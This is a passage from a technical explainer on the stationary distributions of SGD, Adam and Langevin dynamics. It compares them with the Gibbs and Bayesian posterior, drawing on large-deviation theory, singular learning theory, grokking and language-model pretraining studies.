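For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is ½(x² + 3y²). Let the noise be equally strong in x and y, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. In the limit of small steps, x has variance T and y has variance T/3, as in the Gibbs distribution at temperature T. But the correlation between x and y is 0.69, whereas in the Gibbs distribution it is zero.

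Probability also circulates in this example, as it did with two coupled parameters at different temperatures. With constant noise in a quadratic valley, the probability flow can be zero everywhere only if the Hessian and the noise covariance share the same axes, and here they don't. Individual runs therefore tend to circle the minimum in one direction.

Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such loops by training a small network for 100,000 epochs on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and recording the weights after each epoch. The changes in the weights had slow periodic components, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods, which they attribute to circulation. A slow drift would look similar, though, and Kühn and Rosenow found a steady drift in their network. Chaudhari and Soatto also constructed a two-parameter example that settles into a loop around a saddle point, but the drift term in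 that example isn't the gradient of any function, so SGD on a real loss couldn't have it.

### Log-determinant or trace?

Unequal noise matters most when many solutions fit perfectly. Suppose that the solutions with zero loss form a curve, and let s be the position along it. Close to the curve, the loss is

L ≈ ½ Σ kᵢ(s) xᵢ²

where xᵢ is the distance from the curve in direction i and the kᵢ are the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian H. Let σᵢ² be the variance of the minibatch gradient error in direction i. With small steps, xᵢ fluctuates around zero with variance ησᵢ²/(2kᵢ).

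These fluctuations push SGD along the curve, because the loss a short distance away from it depends on s. Writing kᵢ′ for the rate at which kᵢ changes with s, the average force along the curve is

−½ Σ kᵢ′ ⟨xᵢ²⟩ = −(η/4) Σ σᵢ² kᵢ′/kᵢ

If the noise is equal in all directions, σᵢ² = σ² and the force becomes

−(ησ²/4) (log det H)′ = −(T/2) (log det H)′

where the determinant is the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. This is the slope of T log Z in the Laplace approximation, so equal noise pushes SGD towards a higher marginal likelihood. It is also the entropic force that Liu and colleagues found in their river valley, with more than one steep direction.

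If the noise is proportional to the Hessian instead, σᵢ² = akᵢ for some constant a. The curvature in the denominator cancels, and the force is

−(ηa/4) (tr H)′

SGD now moves towards a smaller trace, the sum of the curvatures, which isn't a marginal likelihood.

The determinant and trace of the Hessian can rank solutions differently. For example, one solution might have curvatures (1, 1) and another (0.01, 2.5). Their determinants are 1 and 0.025, so the Laplace approximation gives the second solution √40 ≈ 6.3 times as much weight. Their traces are 2 and 2.51, so noise proportional to the Hessian favours the first. If the noise variance is instead proportional to kᵢ^q, with q between 0 and 1, SGD reduces Σ kᵢ^q, which is smaller for the second solution when q is below about 0.74. SGD can therefore favour the same solution as the marginal likelihood even when the noise differs considerably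 between directions.

The ranking by trace also depends on the units of the parameters, whereas the ratio of the determinants doesn't. Halving the second parameter's unit changes the traces to 1.25 and 0.635, which reverses their order.

### After the loss reaches zero

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem about the limit of small learning rates η. SGD first reaches the set of zero-loss solutions, then moves along it at a rate proportional to η² per step, so a noticeable change takes about 1/η² steps.

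With equal noise, the limit is a random walk along the set plus a push towards lower log det H. The paper's general theorem gives this push a factor of ¼, as in the derivation above, although its corollary for equal noise prints ½. A factor of ¼ gives a stationary density proportional to 1/√(det H), as in the Gibbs distribution, whereas ½ would give 1/det H.

Adding label noise can create gradient noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian. In a regression, researchers randomly shift each example's target by +δ or −δ every time they use the example. At a perfect fit, the gradient of example i is then ±δ∇fᵢ, where fᵢ is the network's output for that example. The covariance of these gradients is δ² times the Hessian.

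The loss has no curvature along the set of solutions, so label noise causes no random movement along it. SGD moves along the set only to reduce the trace of the Hessian. In terms of fast and slow parameters, T_slow is zero and r is infinite, but the slow parameters move towards a low trace instead of a high marginal likelihood.

Without label noise, both kinds of push fade as the fit becomes perfect, because the minibatch noise in such a regression fades too.

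A low trace can still be useful. Li and colleagues study a linear model with d coefficients, each written as u² − v², where only a few of the true coefficients are non-zero. Minimising the trace amounts to minimising a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. For small enough learning rates, SGD with label noise recovers the true coefficients from a number of examples proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients times log d. With 10,000 coefficients and 1,000 examples, gradient descent from very large initial weights retains on average at least 90% of its initial error, whatever the learning rate.

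The theorem assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks. It also assumes that the Hessian has the same rank at every solution, which excludes points where two branches of solutions cross. For the network with output abx, whose solutions form a cross, both kinds of push move the weights towards the centre, where the theorem does not apply. The theorem also covers only movement within one connected set of solutions. Li and colleagues expect the number of steps needed to jump to a different valley to grow exponentially with 1/η.

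### How noise weights separate valleys

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, studied how SGD with a small constant learning rate divides its time between valleys in the long run. They group the points where the gradient is zero into connected components, each consisting of minima, saddle points or maxima. Their theorem gives the share of time near component i as

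P(i) ∝ exp(−Eᵢ/η)

up to a factor of exp(ε/η), where ε can be as small as one likes if η is small enough. This is a Boltzmann distribution over components, with the learning rate as its temperature. The energies Eᵢ depend on both the loss and the noise.

The energies come from the theory of large deviations, which estimates the probability of rare events. It assigns each path an action, which is larger when SGD is less likely to follow that path. Following the gradient downhill has zero action, because SGD does it without help from the noise. Going uphill has positive action, which is larger where the noise is weaker. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the smallest action for a climb of Δ in loss is 2Δ/σ². With two minima, the energy of each is the smallest action of any path to it from the other. With more components, it is the smallest total action of a tree of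 paths that leads to it from all the others.

For equal Gaussian noise, this gives Eᵢ = 2Lᵢ/σ² plus a constant, where Lᵢ is the loss at component i. The share of time is then proportional to exp(−Lᵢ/T) with T = ησ²/2, as in the Gibbs distribution.

When the noise differs between valleys, the minimum with the lowest energy may not have the lowest loss, as *The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions* (Malick, 2026) illustrates. Suppose that minimum P has a loss of 0.2, minimum Q has a loss of 0.1, and the barrier between them has a loss of 1. If the noise variance is 1 in the valley of P and 2 in the valley of Q, the energy barrier is 1.6 for leaving P and 0.9 for leaving Q. At η = 0.1, SGD spends roughly e⁷ ≈ 1,100 times as long near P as near Q, even though P has the higher loss.

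Noise can also create a preference for flat minima that has nothing to do with volume. Azizian and colleagues consider noise whose variance is proportional to both the loss and the curvature, a pattern based on earlier experiments with deep networks. In one dimension, climbing from loss L₀ to loss L₁ out of a valley with curvature k then costs

(2/(σ²k)) log(L₁/L₀)

where σ² now stands for the constant of proportionality. Halving the curvature doubles the cost of leaving, so the expected stay in the valley grows exponentially, while the depth of the valley enters only through a logarithm. In a Gibbs distribution, halving one curvature multiplies the weight by just √2. SGD stays in flat valleys here because the noise in them is weak.

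The theorem doesn't determine whether SGD prefers larger volumes at equal loss. With equal noise, two minima at the same loss have the same energy, and the theorem fixes their odds only to within a factor of exp(ε/η), which grows as η shrinks. If a difference in width made one minimum 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, that ratio would stay the same as η shrinks, so the theorem is compatible with both that ratio and even odds.

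Azizian and colleagues assume some noise in every direction at every point. Minibatch noise can't meet this condition when a network has at least as many parameters as training examples. The condition also fails if the noise vanishes at a perfect fit. To illustrate the theorem, they ran SGD 1,000 times for 20,000 steps on a standard test function with two parameters and four minima. The observed distribution resembled the prediction.

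Chaudhari and Soatto argue that SGD may spend much of its time away from points where the gradient is zero, with a displacement proportional to η/B. Where the theorem's assumptions hold, however, the time SGD spends away from such points becomes exponentially small as η goes to zero, and it spends exponentially less time near any saddle point than near some minimum.

### Subdiffusion and a locally tempered posterior

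In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) try to connect SGD with the Bayesian posterior near degenerate minima, using Watanabe's learning coefficient λ. They start by observing that late in training the weights subdiffuse, meaning they spread more slowly than a random walk. Their distance from the starting point grows as t^(1/w), with w greater than 2, whereas in a random walk it grows as t^(1/2).

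They compare this with diffusion through a porous material, where narrow channels and dead ends slow the spread. Their equation for the density has a time derivative with memory, in which past changes count with a weight that falls as a power of the time since they happened. They set

w = 2λ/d_s

where d_s is the spectral dimension, which measures how fast SGD reaches new territory. The volume that it has visited grows as t^(d_s/2).

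Crossing a region of size ξ takes a time of about ξ^w. Dividing ξ² by this time gives an effective diffusion coefficient

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

In a steady state, the density no longer changes, so the memory term is zero. If λ is constant over a region, so is D, and the density there is proportional to exp(−L/D), in units where the gradient term has strength 1.

This is a Gibbs distribution with temperature D, so under a flat prior SGD samples a tempered posterior with relative temperature τ = nD. Tempering by D is meant to account for accessibility, since SGD rarely visits regions it can't easily reach, even if their posterior probability is high.

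Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the power law for distance on several models. For three small language models with λ between 32 and 76, the distance grew as t^0.32 to t^0.49, and the fits explained 98% of the variation. For three image classifiers that had already learned their task, the exponents were between 0.001 and 0.004, so the weights hardly moved.

These fits support subdiffusion, but they provide little evidence about the role of λ. The researchers calculated d_s from the slope of the distance curve and the estimated λ rather than measuring it independently, so a different λ would fit just as well with a different d_s. They also report that d_s never exceeds λ, as their theory predicts, but this is equivalent to the slope being at most ½.

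To test the tempered posterior, they trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, each from a different random start. The task was to separate two interleaved half-moons of points, with 512 training examples in batches of 128. They sampled the posterior with SGLD, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and SGLD landed in each cluster. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

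This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose ξ by checking which values made the theory fit SGD's solutions. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, and each run lasted only about 10,000 steps. The sampler may therefore have missed regions that SGD never reached.

The formula for D also has problems. At ξ = 0.5, it gives a higher temperature where λ is larger, but the paper's explanation relies on diffusion being faster where λ is small, which requires ξ to be above 1. The temperature is extremely sensitive to ξ. For the image classifier ResNet-18, with λ = 72 and d_s = 0.57, ξ = 0.5 would give a temperature of about 10⁷⁵.

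The most important assumption is that a single number can describe the noise. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian H, and prove that this covariance comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity matrix when the learning rate is small enough or the batches are large enough. But this happens only because all the noise shrinks to zero. The ratios between the noise variances in different directions stay the same, and those ratios determine whether SGD reduces log det H or the trace of H. Their result therefore doesn't show that minibatch noise produces a Gibbs distribution for the loss.

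The theory also requires a local steady state. The paper acknowledges that label noise could instead maintain a permanent circulation, and leaves that case for future work.

### A free energy for functions

Noise that is stronger in some directions of parameter space than in others can be equally strong in every direction in the space of the network's outputs. Label noise is an example, because it shifts every target by the same typical amount. In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this to build a statistical theory of functions instead of parameters.

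Let e be the difference between the network's outputs and the targets, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. With squared loss and no noise, e changes at the rate −Me, where M = JJᵀ. Each eigenvalue of M is the rate at which the network corrects errors along its eigenvector. If M is fixed and the noise in output space is equal in every direction, the part of the dynamics that depends only on e and M has a Gaussian stationary distribution with energy ½eᵀM⁻¹e.

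Many parameter settings can produce the same function, and their number varies from one function to another. Zhang and colleagues represent this by a second matrix, G, the curvature of minus the logarithm of that number, times the noise variance. A direction with a small eigenvalue of G is cheap, because changing the function in that direction hardly reduces the number of settings that produce it. The fluctuations around the current function then contribute the free energy

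(σ²/2) log det(M⁻¹ + G)

where σ² is the strength of the noise. The paper compares different orientations of M while keeping its eigenvalues fixed. The free energy is lowest when M and G have the same axes and the largest eigenvalues of M go with the smallest eigenvalues of G.

For example, let M have eigenvalues 10 and 1, and let G have eigenvalues 0.1 and 2. Apart from a constant, the free energy is (σ²/2) log det(I + MG), where I is the identity matrix. Pairing 10 with 0.1 gives a determinant of 2 × 3 = 6, while pairing 10 with 2 gives 21 × 1.1 = 23.1. The first pairing has the lower free energy, so noise favours networks that learn fastest in the directions where change is penalised least. The force towards this arrangement vanishes without noise.

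According to the paper, smooth changes to a ReLU network's function are easier to make because they require less rearrangement of the places where the function bends. For a one-dimensional input, the bound on the difficulty of a change grows as the fourth power of its frequency, so doubling the frequency multiplies the bound by 16. This would bias training towards smooth functions even while the network's features are changing.

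The free energy resembles the Laplace approximation but measures something different. At a perfect fit, M and the Hessian have the same non-zero eigenvalues. When G is negligible, the free energy contains −log det M, which falls as those eigenvalues grow, while the Laplace approximation penalises large curvatures. The paper avoids a direct conflict by comparing only orientations of M, for which det M is constant.

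Zhang and colleagues also derive the distribution with M held fixed. Whether training rotates M towards a lower free energy depends on how the architecture allows M to change and on how the error and G change with M. Ordinary minibatch noise also doesn't satisfy their condition, because it is weighted by the size of each example's error and is absent in many directions.

### Adam and other preconditioned methods

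Many researchers train large networks with Adam or another preconditioned method, which rescales the gradient before each step. Suppose that the multiplier in direction i is a constant pᵢ. The pull back towards the minimum is then pᵢ times as strong, and the noise variance is pᵢ² times as large, so the variance of xᵢ is

ηpᵢσᵢ²/(2kᵢ)

A Gibbs distribution requires pᵢσᵢ² to be equal in all directions, so the multiplier must be proportional to 1/σᵢ². This is the matrix rule of Mandt and colleagues.

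Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradient. Close to a minimum, the mean gradient is small, so this scales the step by roughly 1/σᵢ. If we ignore momentum and assume that the Hessian's axes line up with the individual parameters, the variance of xᵢ is proportional to σᵢ/kᵢ. With label noise, it is proportional to 1/√kᵢ, which lies between the 1/kᵢ of the Gibbs distribution and the equal variance in all directions under SGD. The push along the set of solutions then reduces the sum of the square roots of the curvatures.

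| method | quantity reduced | value for (1, 1) | value for (0.01, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal noise | log det H | 0 | −3.69 |
| simplified Adam, noise proportional to H | Σ √kᵢ | 2 | 1.68 |
| SGD, noise proportional to H | tr H | 2 | 2.51 |

In this example simplified Adam favours the same solution as the marginal likelihood, and SGD favours the other one. Adam still doesn't sample from the Gibbs distribution, and with other curvatures it could favour a different solution from the marginal likelihood.

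A multiplier that varies with θ distorts the distribution further. In one dimension, applying a multiplier D(θ) to both the gradient and the noise variance gives a density proportional to exp(−L/T)/D(θ), so halving the multiplier somewhere doubles the density there even though the loss is the same. Chaudhari and Soatto's equations include an extra drift term that cancels this effect, but Adam has no such term. Malick names momentum and Adam as open directions for the large-deviations theory.

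Experiments confirm that the choice of optimiser affects what a network learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a digit dataset, one after another. They compared SGD and AdamW, a variant of Adam, with Shampoo, whose preconditioner also accounts for interactions between parameters. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. The researchers present these experiments as illustrations and did not compare the optimisers at equal training loss.

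In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's own tests on digits, Adam had both a lower average λ than SGD (3.1 against 12.5) and a lower average test accuracy (90.4% against 94.1%). But these are averages over many settings of each optimiser, and λ varied widely between runs.

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained four types of network to forecast the volatility of US stocks, using SGD, Adam and Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. In one experiment, they gave all three optimisers the same initial weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions from two optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs with one optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer.

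Those differences barely affect the error. The predictions of two optimisers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but their errors differed in size by less than 0.7% of it. Stock volatility is hard to predict, and a simple linear model had a lower error than any of the networks, so many different functions fit about equally well. The optimisers' predictions may differ less on tasks where the data determine the answer more tightly.

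Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser. Both settings affect the temperature and the implied prior, so the optimisers' predictions could differ even if every optimiser sampled from a Gibbs distribution.

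## Does training last long enough to reach the stationary distribution?

A stationary distribution describes an optimiser's long-run behaviour, but training stops after a finite number of steps. The mixing time is the number of steps an optimiser needs before its distribution is close to the stationary one, wherever it started. For a loss with many separate valleys, the mixing time can be far longer than any training run. The optimiser can move much faster within a valley or along a connected set of solutions. Training may therefore favour regions of larger volume locally without ever reaching the different valleys with the probabilities given by the stationary distribution.

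### Crossing a barrier

To move between valleys, the optimiser has to climb over a pass. Let Δ be the height of the lowest pass above the valley floor. In the Gibbs distribution, the density at the pass is exp(−Δ/T) times the density at the floor, so the optimiser rarely reaches the pass, and the typical wait for a crossing grows as exp(Δ/T). This factor is about 150 when Δ = 5T and about 5 × 10⁸ when Δ = 20T.

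For a single parameter, Hendrik Kramers worked out the mean wait in 1940. In steps of size η, it is

(2π / (η√(k₀k₁))) × exp(Δ/T)

where k₀ is the curvature at the floor and k₁ the downward curvature at the top. With η = 0.1 and both curvatures equal to 1, this gives about 9,300 steps for a barrier of 5T and 3 × 10¹⁰ for one of 20T.

Barriers that look low can be very high in units of T. At the temperature of the Bayesian posterior, T = 1/n, a barrier of 0.01 in mean loss is 500T when there are 50,000 examples, and the exponential factor in the escape time is about 10²¹⁷. At 19.5 times that temperature, the same barrier is 26T and the factor is about 10¹¹, which is still too large for training to cross the barrier.

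With many parameters, the width of the pass matters as well as its height. If the pass is half as wide as the valley in each of 100 directions, the wait is 2¹⁰⁰ times longer, as if the barrier were 69T higher. A pass wider than the valley shortens the wait. The wait also depends on whether the noise is equal in all directions. According to *degeneracies are sticky for sgd*, some analyses suggest that noise aligned with the Hessian lets SGD find flat minima exponentially faster than Langevin noise does. But such noise also changes the stationary distribution, so faster crossings don't necessarily bring SGD closer to the Gibbs distribution.

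### Equilibrium within a valley and between valleys

Inside a valley, the parameters' position along a direction of curvature k stops depending on where they started after about 1/(ηk) steps, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, that is 10 steps for k = 1 and 100,000 steps for k = 0.0001. Along a flat direction, nothing pulls the parameters back, so they spread by a random walk. If each gradient component has variance c across examples and the batch size is B, covering a distance ℓ takes about ℓ²B/(η²c) steps. For η = 0.1, B = 128 and ℓ = 0.1, that is 12,800 steps at c = 0.01 and 128 million at c = 10⁻⁶. Training may therefore be too short to explore even a single valley.

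The claim that training favours regions of high marginal likelihood usually compares separate valleys of the loss, so it requires equilibrium between them. If two valleys are equally deep but one is twice as wide in each of 100 directions, the Gibbs odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of the wider one. But if half of all runs start in each valley and none crosses to the other, the odds stay at 1 to 1, even if every run is in equilibrium within its own valley. The tempered posterior of Hennick and De Baerdemacker likewise describes only a local steady state, if one exists.

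Training could still reach equilibrium between valleys early, while the learning rate is high. In a million steps with the settings used for Kramers' formula, a run typically crosses barriers of up to about 10T. If a tenfold cut in the learning rate then lowers T tenfold, a barrier of 10T becomes 100 times the new T, and the run stays in its current valley. The odds of being in each valley would then reflect the earlier, higher temperature, at which volume matters more relative to fit, while the spread within each valley would shrink to match the lower temperature. The same effect occurs in glass that cools too quickly to equilibrate.

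### Testing for stationarity

Yaida (2019), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived tests that a run can perform on itself. They rest on the fact that, in a stationary state, the average of any function of the parameters stays the same after another step. Take the squared length of the parameter vector and let g be the minibatch gradient. One step changes the squared length to

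|θ − ηg|² = |θ|² − 2η θ·g + η²|g|²

If the average of |θ|² is constant, the last two terms must cancel on average:

⟨θ·g⟩ = (η/2) ⟨|g|²⟩

Both sides of the relation are easy to record during training. If their running averages differ by more than sampling error, the run isn't stationary. Yaida proposes lowering the learning rate when they agree, since further steps at the current rate would bring little progress. The relation is exact for steps of finite size and for any gradient estimate that is correct on average, so it doesn't need the continuous-time approximation used in most temperature formulas.

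Applying the same argument to the loss gives a second relation. For small steps,

⟨|∇L|²⟩ ≈ (η/2) ⟨gᵀHg⟩

where H is the Hessian. If the loss is quadratic and the noise constant, the left-hand side grows almost in proportion to the learning rate at small η. Yaida uses this relation to study the shape of the landscape, including how far it departs from a quadratic.

Passing these tests is necessary for stationarity but far from sufficient. A run that has settled in one valley of the loss passes them, because its averages cover only that valley. A run whose stationary distribution isn't a Gibbs distribution also passes them.

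In scale-invariant networks, the first relation tests only whether the length of the weight vector has settled. The loss gradient contributes nothing to θ·g in these networks, so with weight decay of strength w the left-hand side is just w|θ|², and the relation recovers the formula for the length r\*. The direction of the vector alone determines what the network computes, and it could still be changing steadily when the relation holds.

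### Motion along a set of solutions

An optimiser doesn't need to cross a barrier if a path of perfect solutions connects two regions. Li and colleagues described how it moves along such a path when the solutions form a smooth surface, but they excluded points where branches cross. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies what happens at such points. The process is

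dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where V is a loss with minimum zero, B is Brownian motion and β is the inverse temperature. The run starts at a point where V = 0, and β is very large, so it can't move far from the zero-loss set. As β grows, the time variable stands for ever more steps, which keeps the slow movement along the set visible.

Larsson's main example has two parameters:

V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂)

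Here k₁ and k₂ are positive whole numbers. The loss is zero on both coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Suppose the run starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin. The loss holds x₂ close to zero, where it fluctuates quickly, while x₁ drifts slowly. This is a system of fast and slow parameters at equal temperatures, so the weight of each x₁ is the integral over x₂:

Z(x₁) = ∫ exp(−β x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂)) dx₂

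Substituting y = β^(1/(2k₂)) |x₁|^(k₁/k₂) x₂ turns the exponent into −y^(2k₂), which no longer contains x₁. The change of variable leaves a factor in front:

Z(x₁) ∝ |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂)

The weight grows without limit towards the origin, because x₂ has more room there. The average force is the slope of log Z, so to a good approximation

dx₁ = −(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dt + √2 dB

The pull towards the origin grows without bound as x₁ approaches zero, and the process always reaches the origin. If k₁ < k₂, |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂) has a finite integral near zero, so the process can leave again and keep passing through the origin. If k₁ ≥ k₂, the integral is infinite and the process can't return to the x₁-axis.

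With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, the loss is x₁⁴x₂². A process that starts at x₁ = 1 on the x₁-axis reaches the origin after an average time of ½ and never goes back along that axis. On the x₂-axis the weight is |x₂|^(−1/2), which has a finite integral near zero, so the process wanders along that axis forever. Because the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance from the x₂-axis and as the square of the distance from the x₁-axis, the x₂-axis has a larger volume of near-optimal parameters around it. The learning coefficient λ therefore falls from ½ to ¼ when the process moves to the x₂-axis.

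With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the loss is a²b², as for the network with output abx, and its minima are the two axes. Both axes now have λ = ½, and the origin, where they cross, has the same λ but a higher multiplicity. The process stops at the origin whichever axis it starts on. If it starts at x₁ = 1, the probability that it has stopped by time t is exp(−1/(4t)), which reaches one half at t = 0.36. If the Langevin noise is as strong as minibatch noise with η = 0.1, B = 128 and c = 0.01, t = 0.36 corresponds to about 920,000 steps.

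These traps are exact only in the limit of infinite β. At finite β the process can leave the centre of the cross, and the stationary distribution concentrates there very slowly as β increases. In the square from −1 to 1, the central square from −0.1 to 0.1 covers 1% of the area. It holds 18% of the Gibbs distribution at β = 10,000, 55% at β = 10⁸, and 90% only at about β = 10³⁹.

### The general theorem and its limits

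For a general loss, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into strata of points with the same λ and multiplicity. One stratum is deeper than another if its λ is smaller, or if their λs are equal and its multiplicity is higher. In the cross, the centre is one stratum and the four arms, excluding the centre, together form the other.

The theorem is about the process's Dirichlet form, which for a function f is the integral of |∇f|² exp(−βV). This form measures how quickly f varies along the process, and its values for all suitable f determine the process completely. Larsson multiplies the form by β^λ (log β)^(1−m) and shows that the rescaled form converges on each stratum to a similar integral with a limiting weight. The theorem covers functions that vanish near deeper strata and whose gradients run along the stratum.

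The limiting integral describes a continuous random motion within the stratum. Inside the region under study, this motion can end only by reaching a deeper stratum. Larsson therefore proposes that, over its whole evolution, the process descends through ever more singular strata to the deepest one it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set.

Convergence of the Dirichlet forms is weaker than convergence of the process itself. Larsson leaves the latter open, along with the problem of joining the motions on separate strata into one process. Weight decay causes no difficulty if its strength stays fixed as β grows. It multiplies the weight by a Gaussian factor and adds a pull towards the origin of parameter space.

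The assumptions are more restrictive for neural networks. The loss must be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks, and the noise must be equal in every direction. Noise proportional to the Hessian would need a different method. The theorem also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's λ describes the expected loss as the dataset grows. Larsson calls the link between the two an open problem. Finally, the theorem doesn't compare zero-loss sets separated by a barrier, so it can't show that training reaches equilibrium between valleys.

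### Does anything draw SGD to singular points?

In the discussion under *My impression of singular learning theory*, a reader accepted that SGD would be attracted to broad valleys but saw no mechanism drawing it to points where valleys cross. The post's author replied that the centre of the cross has many more nearly optimal settings around it than other points on the cross do. This argument is about the stationary distribution and depends on SGD reaching it. *developmental interpretability* had informally sketched a mechanism in which singularities trap Brownian motion on the minimum-loss set.

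Larsson's calculation makes that idea precise for Langevin noise. In the cross, the force 1/x₁ points towards the centre from anywhere on an arm, with no barrier in the way. The objection therefore fails for Langevin noise in this example, and probably well beyond it.

The objection still holds for plain SGD. Every example's gradient is zero on the cross, so SGD has no noise there and stays at the first point it reaches, however far from the centre.

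Label noise restores a pull towards the centre. Away from the centre, it makes b fluctuate with the same variance at every a, so the average force on a is proportional to a. The pull therefore weakens near the centre, whereas in Larsson's process it becomes infinite there.

Symmetry can also trap SGD. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every minibatch gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical. A talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, points out that each pair of neurons in a layer has its own set of parameter values where this happens. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has 499,500 such sets. Langevin noise would separate the two neurons at once, because it is independent for every weight.

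Whether SGD moves towards such a set from outside depends on the noise. Let z be the distance from the set, and suppose that each step multiplies z by 1 − η(k + ε), where ε is random with mean zero and variance s². The average change in log z is approximately −ηk − η²s²/2. With η = 0.1, s = 1 and k = −0.01, the loss gradient alone would increase z, but log z still falls by about 0.004 per step on average. Noise can therefore draw SGD towards a symmetric, degenerate solution even where the loss decreases away from it. This effect comes from noise that shrinks near the set, so it isn't evidence that SGD samples from a Gibbs distribution.

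### Grokking as a change of valley

Some networks fit their training data early but predict held-out examples badly until much later, when their predictions suddenly improve. This is called grokking. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret it as a move from a memorising region with high λ to a generalising region with lower λ. If they're right, a run that stopped when the training loss first became small would return a solution that the posterior doesn't favour.

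They study addition modulo a prime p. The network has K hidden neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of its inputs, and p outputs. The input has 2p entries that encode the two numbers. Each neuron therefore has 3p weights, but rescaling its incoming weights and compensating in its outgoing ones changes nothing, which leaves 3p − 1 directions that affect the output. For a generic solution that uses all K neurons and isn't too wide for the formula, the learning coefficient is

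λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues freeze the hidden weights at random values and train only the output weights. They find that λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

The formulas don't by themselves predict a fall in λ. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in the main experiment, the memorising value is at most 27,136 and the generic value for the generalising solution is 80,896. The generalising solution gets the lower λ only if the trained network effectively uses fewer than about 340 of its neurons, or fewer still if the memorising value is below its upper bound. Cullen and colleagues allow for fewer effective neurons and describe their formula as a reference value. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula leaves out every direction in which the hidden weights could move.

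The measurements fit the account better. Cullen and colleagues estimated λ from the training data alone and averaged the curves over 100 random seeds. As training continued, λ rose to a peak and then fell, while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. The trace of the Hessian changed similarly until the end of grokking, then started to rise while λ kept falling towards a plateau. In other experiments, the final λ grew linearly with both p and K, as the generic formula predicts.

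So λ falls as the network starts to generalise, but the cause remains uncertain. Noise might carry the parameters over a barrier or move them along a connected set of nearly perfect solutions. Weight decay might also move them steadily towards smaller weights, with the fall in λ as a side effect. Comparing when each run generalises could help distinguish these explanations. Waits for a barrier crossing are random and roughly exponential, so their standard deviation should be about as large as their mean, whereas a steady drift would give similar times for every seed. Cullen and colleagues do not claim to derive the timing, and they leave the link between the posterior and SGD's dynamics open.

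### Valleys in language-model pretraining

Language models rarely fit their training text perfectly, so minibatch noise persists to the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, propose that this noise determines which valley the model ends up in. For minima with loss Lᵢ and Hessian Hᵢ, their formula is

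P(valley i) ∝ exp(−Fᵢ/T), where Fᵢ = Lᵢ + (T/2) log det Hᵢ

This is the Laplace approximation to the Gibbs distribution, with T proportional to η/B. Increasing the batch size 16-fold multiplies the loss differences in the exponent by 16 and leaves the volume term unchanged. Increasing the batch size should therefore shift the preference from wide valleys towards deep ones.

The proof assumes that every minimum has curvature in all directions and that the preconditioned noise has exactly the form a Gibbs distribution requires. This generally fails for Adam. The formula also describes only the stationary distribution and does not bound the time a run needs to reach it.

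The main experiments used models with 93 million and 170 million parameters, built on the LLaMA-2 architecture and trained with AdamW. In one set of experiments, the 170-million-parameter model trained for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches gave a lower final loss. After training with smaller batches, the loss rose more slowly when Zhou and colleagues moved the weights in a random direction.

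Those results are weak evidence about the choice of valley. At an equal number of steps, the largest batches processed 16 times as much text as the smallest (about 160 billion tokens versus 10 billion), and the extra text alone could explain the lower loss. The runs were also short compared with the time needed to reach equilibrium. At the learning rate of 2⁻¹⁰, the step sizes sum to only about 20, so along directions with a preconditioned curvature below about 0.05, the model would not settle even within one valley.

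Zhou and colleagues also tested the role of η/B more directly by changing the settings partway through training. They cut η/B 16-fold by raising the batch size 16-fold, cutting the learning rate 16-fold, or doing both fourfold, and the three loss curves were nearly identical. Cutting only the learning rate, by a factor of 4, left η/B four times higher than in those runs and gave a different curve. This supports η/B as the quantity that matters late in training.

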